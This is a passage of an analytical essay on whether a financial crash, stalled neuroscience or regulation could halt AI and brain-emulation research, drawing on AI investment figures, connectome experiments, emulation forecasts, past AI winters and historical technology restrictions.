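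AI developers depend on investors even more. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, even as it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. Investors have become somewhat harder to persuade. OpenAI first aimed to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*.

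Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, during a steep fall in AI stocks, and investors still paid more than the company had first asked. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the proceeds as $107.3 billion, including a private sale to other companies. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

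Only $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Together with the new money, that would cover the first year's payments more than three times over, but only about a quarter of the full commitment. The rest has to come from future customers or investors. The listing therefore protects Anthropic quite well against a bad year in the markets, but much less well against a five-year downturn.

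The buyers in the private share sale included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft. All of them make or design chips, or rent out computing, so part of what Anthropic spends comes back to them as revenue. This works well while AI is growing, but in a slump the suppliers would lose sales and their investments would lose value at the same time, just when the developers most needed their support.

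### What a crash would stop

Two months of falling share prices partly tested how fragile AI investment is. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains*, relaying a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that the main American share index fell 11.6% from its record of 6 October and that Nvidia lost 48% from its peak. It also explains how a fall could reinforce itself. Lower share prices make it harder to raise money, so companies postpone data centres. Suppliers of chips and equipment then get fewer orders, and their lower revenues reduce investment again.

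It is too early to know whether this process has begun. According to Head Topics' *AI Stocks Rally for Third Day as Oil Jumps*, by 1 December the index was back within 5.4% of its record and Nvidia was about 34% below its own. In late October, before the worst of the fall, the four large companies had said they would spend more in 2027. Weaker borrowers showed clearer signs of strain. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, reached a record. WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record* reports that several technology companies had withdrawn planned listings and that OpenAI had postponed its own until 2027.

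A longer crash would probably hurt frontier training much more than research in general. The next generation of training runs needs data centres that companies haven't built yet, and those projects are the easiest to cancel. Existing machines would keep working. Alphabet spends about 65% of its infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, so most of the servers it installed in 2026 should last until about 2032. It spends the rest on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If a company went bankrupt, its creditors would have strong reason to sell the machines or rent them out cheaply.

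But owning chips doesn't guarantee that researchers get to use them. Impatient investors might insist on profits, and a developer could then move chips from experiments to serving paying customers. If Whitfill and colleagues are right about experiments, algorithms would improve more slowly even though the company still had as many chips.

Some frontier training might also continue inside companies with other sources of income. Google builds leading models, and its parent, Alphabet, earned a profit of $26 billion in the third quarter, mostly from older businesses such as search advertising. The four large companies together still had positive free cash flow over the past year, so they could have funded that year's construction without net borrowing. They could not keep increasing construction spending at the same rate without lenders. Their income would also fall in a crash, because OpenAI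 and Anthropic are among the biggest buyers of the computing they sell.

Research outside the largest companies could become easier in some ways. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall about fourfold a year even if investment did not grow. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, which a university group could afford. But most of that reduction comes from better algorithms. If only the hardware improved, by 1.5 times a year, the job would still cost about $88 million.

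### Could a lost boom be restarted?

There is an argument that if the present boom collapsed, another would be hard to start. Investors finance enormous projects partly because they expect other investors to finance the next stage. After heavy losses, they would want evidence of large profits, which developers might be unable to provide without the larger models that investors had refused to fund. Chip makers left with idle factories would be slow to build new ones, and skilled engineers would find other work. AI research has lost its funding before and needed years to recover. If investors gave up when AGI needed only one more tenfold increase in spending, the opportunity might not return for decades.

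Even if a crash stopped AI research, a second attempt would cost less than the first, partly because published methods and many trained models would still be available. A $10 billion training run that a crash made unaffordable would cost about $1.3 billion five years later if the price of computing kept falling at its usual rate. Chip makers would probably invest less during a slump, but even if hardware improved at half the usual rate, the run would cost about $3.6 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than $5 billion a month. Some of that would disappear in a crash, but customers who find AI useful would not all stop paying because share prices had fallen. Governments might also pay for large training runs if they expected a military advantage, as Dafoe's argument about competition suggests.

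The reply is a convincing answer to the claim that a crash would end research for good. It is a weaker one to the prediction of a long delay, especially if progress depends mainly on scale. Genewein and colleagues think the cost of scaling could then be a major bottleneck, but only a marginal one if progress comes mainly from new algorithms.

A slump that kept spending flat for five years would delay progress by about three and a half years if algorithms depend on compute in the way that Whitfill and colleagues assume, because those five years would bring only as much progress as a year and a half did at the old pace. If algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, the delay would be about two years. A deep cut in spending would cause a longer delay, because companies would first have to return to their earlier level of spending.

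## Brain emulation: experiments, costs, forecasts and consciousness

Uploading depends much less on new chips and data centres than AI does. Brain researchers mainly lack measurements, especially of living, working brains.

### What an emulation needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap for the field after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Its central hypothesis is that a brain could be copied from a complete description of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes, without anyone understanding how the brain produces thought. Programmers run old computer games on new machines in much the same way, by imitating the old processor without needing to understand the game.

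The description starts with a connectome, a map of which neurons connect and through how many synapses (the junctions between them). To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. AI software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a job called proofreading. Electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules that affect how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires.

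Researchers therefore also need recordings from living brains, to estimate these missing values and to check the finished model against activity it was not fitted to. The most useful experiments stimulate chosen neurons, often with light, and measure how the others respond, because neurons can be active together without influencing each other.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it once seemed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulation the size of a human brain needs one to three petabytes of memory and about 10^19 calculations a second. A leading AI chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so roughly 3,500 to 10,000 chips could hold the simulation. Developers already train language models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Moving signals between the chips quickly enough is harder than providing the memory. The estimate also assumes simplified neurons, and a simulation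 that had to track individual molecules would need vastly more memory and computation.

Nobody knows which details matter. The minimum criteria proposed by Zanichelli and colleagues allow "point neurons", which treat a whole cell as one electrical unit, and a critic could reasonably object that this leaves out too much. The criteria are also partly a convention. The first edition of their report required 90% of the neurons for a "whole brain", and the later web edition raised this to 95%.

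Even a good emulation would not behave exactly like the original brain for long. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a system of only three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences between the two would grow. They count an emulation as successful if its behavior falls within the range expected of the original under the same random disturbances. This criterion is sensible, but it means a tester cannot simply run the two side by side and look for a mismatch.

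### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand. Nobody has yet emulated the worm, which suggests that a connectome alone is not enough to emulate a brain.

Nobody has fully emulated even a worm's brain. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can simulate basic crawling, but signals run only from the simulated neurons to the body, so the worm cannot respond to what it touches. BAAIWorm, from 2024, also sends signals from the body back to the neurons, and its worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that it includes only 136 neurons. Nobody had measured the strengths of the connections, so its designers adjusted them until the activity resembled recordings. Real worms also learn, sleep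 and search for mates, which BAAIWorm does not simulate.

This is partly because signals in the worm do not always follow the wiring. One group activated neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons across 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from predictions based on the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they don't touch. The worm's genes encode more than 300 signalling peptides, and none of the simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them. Up to half of the synaptic connections also vary from one worm to another.

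Recordings are scarce even for an animal this small. The largest studies record about half of the worm's neurons, less than twice a second. A model trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead. By extrapolation, predicting 180 steps ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Forty years without a worm emulation show that a wiring diagram is not enough to build one, but they leave open whether a well-funded attempt would succeed. Biologists could not control neurons with light in living worms until 2005, and no single institute has ever had the money and staff to collect all the data a model needs.

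### Zebrafish larvae

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons. Because its brain is transparent, researchers have been able to record more than 70,000 of them at once, but only about once a second, which is far too slow to detect individual spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send).

Models of the fish reproduce particular abilities. In one, which did not use a connectome, a simulated fish held its position in moving water by sight alone, and so did a robot with the same controller. In another, which covered about 2.4% of the brain, researchers used the wiring of about 3,000 neurons from one fish to predict how groups of neurons in 20 other fish would respond to eye movements. The predictions were broadly correct.

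A group that includes Google researchers recorded two hours of brain activity from a single larval fish, then imaged the same brain to map its connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome within about a year. With both datasets, researchers will be able to test directly how much of one animal's activity follows from its own wiring. So far, software trained on the recordings alone predicts the next moment of activity fairly well but longer stretches badly, and adding data from two other fish did not help.

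### The fruit fly and the claims of 2026

The adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons in its brain, is the most complex animal for which researchers have a finished connectome. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used that connectome to build a working model of the brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. They adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse, to match the known response to sugar. The model then agreed with 91% of 164 experimental tests, mostly on feeding and grooming. That is impressive for such a simple model, though feeding and grooming are well-studied behaviours with well-mapped circuits.

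In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter. Much of the field had thought this was probably decades away, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*.

Eon Systems claims far less in its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of fly vision and an existing simulated body. A few of the brain model's output neurons switched on controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected things like turning speed. The visual activity shown in the video had little influence on what the fly did, and the model largely lacked learning, hunger and hormones. Eon warns against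 treating the result as proof that brain structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body that can already walk will turn almost any signal into plausible behaviour. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so it has no obvious reason to play down a real success. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) supports the criticism with a deliberately absurd experiment, which linked the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. The researchers wired the fly's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. All the learning had happened in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues argue that random wiring would have worked equally well in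 place of the worm's.

Two later preprints tried to rely more on the wiring. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used a newer connectome that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, and did no training. Their model fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas with obstacles. It reached 18% when they rewired the network at random but kept each neuron's number of connections, and 2% when they switched off its senses and replayed the same leg commands. Weakening the synapses that flies are thought to change when they learn also made it avoid an odour it had previously approached.

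This may be weaker evidence than it looks that the wiring produced the navigation, because the interface contained a fixed rule for turning, based on the balance between the brain's "approach" and "avoid" signals. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the system and found that this rule produced the navigation, while the network supplied only a single number, the balance. If he is right, the rewired flies failed because their number was wrong, and the experiment does not show that the connectome can guide a fly to food.

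Muñoz Arias also ran two complete connectomes, one from a female and one from a male, in simulated bodies. Driven by this wiring, the simulated flies extended the proboscis towards sugar and resisted pushes to a leg. They never stayed upright or coordinated their six legs, and stable flight needed a separately trained controller. Neither of these preprints has been peer reviewed, and Muñoz Arias is the sole author of his, so other groups still need to repeat the work.

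Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function is known, and seven behaved as they should. The failures suggest some of what a connectome leaves out. The escape pathway failed until they added an electrical connection missing from the connectome. An odour activated 68% of the neurons in one learning centre, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, until they weakened one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

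In one control experiment, Muñoz Arias swapped the connections of neurons within each cell type, and the simulated fly still responded normally to sugar. A model could therefore pass that test with the wiring of a typical fly, or even with wiring that no fly has ever had. An uploaded mind would have to preserve the details that distinguish one brain from another, and the fly experiments have barely begun to test those.

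### Mice and people

Emulating a mammal's brain is much further away. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Proofreaders have finished checking only a small fraction of those neurons. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

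Researchers have run simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain, but these test whether computers can handle a network of that size. Nobody has a map of the human brain's connections, so the researchers filled them in using statistical rules. The simulations do not model any particular person's brain or reproduce anyone's behaviour.

### What a connectome would cost

The worm's connectome cost about $16,000 a neuron in today's money. Recent zebrafish work costs roughly $100 a neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues project about $1 by 2030. They use budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one as thresholds, which allow about $14 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons and just over $1 for each of a person's 86 billion. At today's $100 a neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one almost $9 trillion.

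The projection is ambitious, because the cost fell by a factor of about 160 in the four decades after 1986 and would have to fall by another factor of 100 in about five years. AI could make this possible by taking over the proofreading. For the fly brain, people spent about 19 minutes on each neuron, down from more than 11 hours in an earlier project. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain would still take 22 million hours, or a year's work for 11,000 people, and mouse neurons are longer and more tangled than a fly's. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, put the cost of a whole mouse connectome in the billions of dollars, mostly for proofreading. Newer software makes far fewer errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that proofreading a cubic millimetre now costs about as much as imaging it.

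These sums are small next to spending on AI. The four largest technology companies together make about $2 billion a day in capital investments in 2026, so a mouse connectome at the $1 billion threshold would cost them half a day's investment. The field competes for money with the rest of neuroscience, but a government or company that wanted the result could afford it.

### Why recordings are now the main limit

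Money can buy a connectome more easily than a full recording of brain activity, because microscopes can image a preserved brain over many years. A living brain moves, scatters light and ages, and faster recording generally means recording fewer neurons or seeing them less clearly. Nobody has yet recorded even 90% of the neurons in any animal at once with single-cell detail. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, just over 1% of the brain. In people, doctors record from tiny areas, and only when a patient needs treatment anyway.

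Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record a whole mammalian brain in such detail in the foreseeable future. They suggest that researchers instead measure everything in worms, flies and fish, learn to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure and molecules, and apply the same rules to mammals. In flies, only about 0.01% of neuron pairs are directly connected, so if unconnected neurons hardly affect each other, there are ten thousand times fewer interactions to measure. That assumption is risky, because many of the worm's signals travel outside the wiring. No one knows whether rules learned from a fly would hold in a human cortex.

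The outlook is better for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. Their estimates may be optimistic, since they hope to attract funders and Shiu, a co-author, owns shares in Eon Systems.

### How two large projects stalled

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate brain tissue in great biological detail. In 2009 he said a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. By 2015 his team had published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. They had measured some of the cells and connections and inferred the rest.

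Markram also led the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised its management and narrow aims and threatened a boycott. Markram lost control of the project, which then focused on databases and computing tools for other researchers. The project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain in 2024, and neither had simulated a human brain.

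The two projects tried to simulate a brain before anyone had the connectome or the recordings needed to work out what the simulation should contain. No law, disaster or shortage of computers stopped them, but when the promised result failed to appear, other scientists wanted the money for different work. The same could happen again if companies announce uploads that turn out to be demonstrations. The Carboncopies Foundation fears that this would lead to a loss of trust and then of funding. The two projects are better evidence that schedules can slip badly than that brain emulation is a dead end, because much of what they built remains useful and the connectomes they lacked are now becoming available for small animals.

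### Forecasting the first human emulation

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates when brain emulation could arrive by simulating 100,000 possible futures with randomly chosen values and counting the outcomes. Each run sets how much detail an emulation needs, which determines the computing power required, along with a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a future path for computing prices. In the model, large-scale scanning research begins within 30 years and takes roughly ten years to succeed. Neuroscientists then need a much more uncertain amount of time to learn how to turn scans into working models. Emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

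The answer depends heavily on the assumed path of computing prices:

| Path of computing prices | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Hardware never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, data from the first versions | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% of runs |
| Levels off, data from version 1.2 | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% of runs |
| Steady exponential improvement | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None, given enough time |

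Such medians cover only the runs in which emulation arrives, though people often quote them without saying so. Across all runs, including the 20% in which hardware never suffices, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is about 40%. With the older data, the chance by 2059 is about 25%.

Sandberg himself questions the levelling off, because it puts a permanent floor under the cost of computing. Physics limits what a kilogram of matter or a joule of energy can compute, but it does not fix a price, and a sufficiently rich society might be able to afford far more. In this model, removing the floor makes eventual success more likely but the median date about 50 years later. The delay arises because a single exponential curve has to fit the slow progress of earlier decades as well as the faster progress after 2000, so it predicts slower improvement in the coming decades.

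Sandberg says readers should treat the predictions with great caution, since they mostly combine his own guesses. The model also assumes that the neuroscience problem can be solved and that nothing interrupts the work. It is most useful for comparing bottlenecks. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the runs, and neuroscience in 35%. If simplified neuron models are enough, today's AI data centres have already removed much of the hardware problem, and the date depends mainly on neuroscience, which Sandberg found hardest to estimate.

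Neuroscientists expect a longer wait. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them for *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could in principle recover memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and about the same chance that a preserved brain could be the basis of a successful emulation. The median predicted dates for emulation were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

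These are guesses about a technology that few of the respondents work on. But their forecast of 2045 for a worm is much less optimistic than the hope of emulating fish and flies within the decade. The 40% is lower than one might expect, given that the respondents mostly agreed on where memories are stored. They agreed much less about which physical details matter, and a scan that missed those details would lose the memories.

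A later date also leaves more time for interruptions. If the chance of a permanent halt is a constant 1% per year from 2026 on, research has about a 68% chance of lasting until 2064, but only about a 37% chance of lasting until 2125.

### Would advanced AI help, or make emulation pointless?

AI already does most of the tracing in connectomics, and the fall in costs depends on it. Better systems could finish the proofreading, fit models to data and choose which experiments to run. They would help less with recording brain activity, because people still have to build the microscopes and keep animals alive under them. A superintelligence might invent a much better way to measure a living brain, but nobody can say how soon, or whether one is physically possible for a brain as large as ours.

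Advanced AI could also remove a reason to fund brain emulation. Sandberg estimates that an emulation would begin to compete with human workers once it cost about a million dollars to run. If AI systems do the same work for less, employers have no need for emulated workers. Medical research would remain a motive, as would some people's wish to survive their own deaths, which AI does not satisfy. If AI arrives first, uploading probably becomes cheaper to develop but loses its largest commercial market. Whether it happens would depend on whether people, or the AI systems they rely on, chose to fund it.

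A ban on AI research would have mixed effects too. Imaging could continue with the existing tracing software, though that software might stop improving. Investors who could no longer fund superintelligence might turn to emulation as another route to machine minds, and governments might then extend the ban to cover it. If the ban did not stop chip production, computers would keep improving while neuroscientists worked. In some of Sandberg's runs, neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, and by the time the first emulation arrives, a million dollars can run billions of copies. Regulators who wanted to avoid sudden change might find such an arrival no easier to manage than AI.

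### Would an emulation be conscious?

Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "mind emulation" only for a model detailed and correct enough to produce conscious experience. If it emulates a particular mind, they call it a "person emulation".

Chalmers argues that a computer program could be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, so the person behaves normally throughout. If the finished brain has no experiences, they must have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron ended a full inner life. If the experiences faded, someone halfway through would see only a dull pink while sincerely insisting that they saw bright red, with nothing wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that the experiences most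 probably remain.

A critic of Chalmers's argument can accept that the person's experience fades. The chips ensure that the person keeps saying "bright red" whatever happens to the experience, so saying it is not evidence that the experience remains. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when patients who have gone blind deny it and seem to mean it. But these patients usually have other damage, and Chalmers's imagined person has none. The argument makes fading seem strange but doesn't show that it is impossible.

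Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that an emulation on an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness. The theory identifies consciousness with a physical organisation in which the parts of a system constrain one another so much that the whole does more than the parts could separately. Its supporters say ordinary processors have very little of this organisation, whatever software they run, but hardware with physical connections like a brain's might be conscious. Someone who holds the theory could therefore agree with Chalmers about a brain made of neuron-like chips and still deny that a program in a data centre feels anything.

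Other critics think that consciousness requires biology. The philosopher John Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. Some neuroscientists tie experience to metabolism and to keeping a body alive, which a program doesn't do. The usual reply is that simulating some processes also carries them out, as when a simulated calculator adds numbers. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition, so neither comparison settles the question.

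If the critics are right, research could continue without interruption, produce excellent emulations of human brains and never upload anyone.

### Would it be the same person?

Even if an emulation is conscious and remembers the original's life, it might be a different person. Chalmers considers a scan that leaves the original unharmed. Two people then wake up with the same memories, and the one in the old body would hardly agree to die on the grounds that he also exists in a computer. If the copy is a different person in that case, it is hard to see how destroying the original would make them the same person.

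The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that whether an uploaded mind is the same person as the original matters less than people think. When we want to survive, he said, we want our memories, plans and character to continue. These can continue in two people, even though two people cannot both be identical to one. On his view, uploading would preserve most of what we care about in survival. Others would say that the original person has died and the upload is a very good imitation.

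Chalmers thinks a person is most likely to survive uploading if their brain is replaced gradually, because there is no moment at which one person ends and another begins. Present methods, by contrast, can map a connectome at the level of synapses only by cutting a dead brain into thin slices, so the first person uploaded this way would have to accept the version of the procedure in which survival is most doubtful.

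Behaviour cannot settle whether an emulation is conscious or whether it is the same person as the original. A faithful emulation would say that it was conscious, describe its childhood and object to being switched off either way, because the brain it copied would have done so. A test could expose a poor copy, for example one that invented memories, but a good copy would pass because it behaves like the original. Experiments on living people may eventually provide indirect evidence by favouring one theory of consciousness over another, but two theories can agree about every living human brain and still disagree about whether a computer is conscious.

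## Historical cases of research that stalled or was given up

AI researchers lost funding over unkept promises decades before the large brain-simulation projects did. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be technically able to do every human job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes this forecast in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, among other examples of founders who badly overestimated their methods. The evidence for a broad collapse is good only for the late 1980s, when the expert-system market failed. Histories of AI usually also describe two earlier collapses, which began with an American report on machine translation in 1966 and a British report on AI in 1973.

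### Machine translation after 1966

In 1954 a computer translated a few carefully chosen Russian sentences into English. American military, intelligence and science agencies hoped for a machine that could translate Soviet research, and by the mid-1960s they had spent about $20 million on machine translation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, estimates that only $12–13 million of this paid for American research on translation, since much of the rest went on computer equipment.

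The agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964 to judge the results. The committee found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Outside translators could deliver a document in 65 days, while the Air Force's translation system took 109, mostly because people had to correct and prepare its output. The committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future and recommended paying for tools to help human translators instead.

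Hutchins says that substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. He also describes ten years of general neglect, and Hutchins (2014) says research virtually ended "for over a decade". Part of the decline came before the ALPAC report. Projects at three universities had closed by 1964, and the best-known one, at Georgetown, had received no money since 1963. The University of Texas continued until 1975 and resumed in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Researchers in Canada, France and Germany also continued. ALPAC had considered only the American government's need to read Russian, so its conclusions gave other countries little reason to stop.

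The committee's chairman, John Pierce, urged support for computational linguistics in a letter included in the report (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), because some people feared that sponsors would cut its funding too.

### Britain and the Lighthill report

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review AI. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he saw real gains in factory automation and thought computers had helped psychology and neurology, but he dismissed research into AI for its own sake. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council had steered this supposedly independent report in advance. Haigh says the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the main British centre for AI.

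British support for AI fell, though it is hard to say by how much. In 1982 two reviewers recommended a significant increase in Edinburgh's staff and facilities. One of them, Roger Needham, had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973. Alvey, a large national computing programme, began in 1983, so the delay in Britain was probably about ten years.

Many histories say that the report also caused cuts abroad, but Haigh doubts this. Separately, in 1973 the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency, later called DARPA, from funding work without a direct military purpose, which mostly affected a few famous laboratories. Membership of the main American professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, during what people now call the first AI winter. Joining a society costs little, so the figures show growing interest but not necessarily more research. Still, they are hard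 to reconcile with a general collapse.

### The expert-system bust

An expert system applies rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, its leading promoter, claimed that a few hundred rules could match a highly skilled professional. The computer maker DEC said that its own systems, which configured customers' orders, saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold similar software and expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. In 1983 DARPA began a programme for which it promised military applications, including self-driving vehicles.

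Drew McDermott, who later criticised Chalmers's argument about superintelligence, described a worst case for AI research at a conference in 1984. Within five years, he said, the military programme might fail, every start-up might close, and researchers might rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He called this unlikely, but much of it happened.

Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how companies bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists, then had to hire other specialists to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC employed 59 people for this, which few of its imitators could afford. Cheaper general-purpose computers could soon run Lisp well enough that there was little reason to buy workstations built for it. DARPA gave up its vehicle project at the end of 1987 and moved its money to scientific supercomputing.

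Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Mentions of AI in English-language books fell by more than two-thirds between the peak and 2010. Both measures overstate the loss of research, because many people continued their work under names such as "machine learning" or "business logic". Universities kept teaching AI, and in South Korea funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

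### What advanced during the winter

Neural networks, the basis of today's language models, improved while AI was out of fashion. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a practical way to train networks with several layers. The method calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts that connection accordingly. Researchers at Bell Labs, including Yann LeCun, used it to train networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial machines were using such networks to read cheques.

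The boom had done little for neural networks. AI textbooks of the time ignored them or dismissed them in a sentence or two, and the money went to rule-based systems. Haigh argues that the loss of faith in those systems made room for other ideas. But neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, largely because they needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1986.

The slumps probably delayed modern AI by less time than they lasted, because chips kept getting cheaper throughout as people bought computers for other purposes. Funding was scarce for ten to twenty years in American machine translation and for about ten in British AI, and the expert-system slump lasted about 25 years from peak to full recovery. If computing power was the main constraint, the total delay may have been only a few years. If more funding would have let people find better methods sooner, it could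 have been ten years or more. This range is little better than a guess, because we can't observe what would have happened with more funding.

A slump today might delay research longer than earlier slumps did, because a small university group can no longer do leading work on neural networks, as it could in 1986.

### Technologies that people restricted

Sponsors abandoned AI because it disappointed them. People have also held back technologies that worked, or that they expected to work, because they feared the consequences or disliked the costs.

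In 1974, soon after biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone experiments that might create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, they complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, which the American government turned into formal guidelines in 1976. The pause lasted between seven months and two years, depending on the experiment. Scientists and companies had a great deal to gain by continuing, and by 1978 the new company Genentech had made human insulin in bacteria. The agreement was much easier to keep because the biologists had promised only to wait.

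Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. The bans may be only part of the reason. Cloning animals often fails or produces unhealthy offspring, and hardly anyone would make money from cloning a child. Military use would also be slow, because cloned soldiers would take about 18 years to reach adulthood.

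Rules against heritable genome editing, which changes DNA that a child can pass on, have been less effective. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited in secret with a small team. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, which may have deterred others, and no similar birth has been confirmed outside his project. Few people lose much by waiting for the technology, because parents can usually avoid passing on a disease more safely by having a clinic test their embryos and select a healthy one.

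Supersonic airliners mainly failed as a business. Congress ended funding for an American model in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. The ban was easy to enforce because people under the flight path could hear a violation. Britain and France flew Concorde from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel and few airlines wanted it. No airline has offered supersonic flights since, though air forces have kept flying supersonic aircraft throughout. Several companies want to try again, and in 2025 the American president ordered regulators to lift the ban.

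Nuclear power is a better example of a valuable technology that regulation held back. No American reactor started after 1978 was finished until 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. In 1973 officials expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of American electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, mostly blames increasingly strict safety rules. Cheap gas and slower growth in demand for electricity also discouraged new plants, so regulation probably explains only part of the decline. The rules were easy to enforce because power stations can't be hidden. But the restraint was never worldwide. Italy banned nuclear power while France relied on it, and China is still building reactors.

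Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, which was a relatively small sacrifice because its leaders already had nuclear weapons and considered germs slow and unpredictable. A 1972 treaty banned developing or possessing biological weapons but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, but its leaders apparently thought the weapons were worth having, and they secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and lasted until about 1992. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

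### When the stakes were larger

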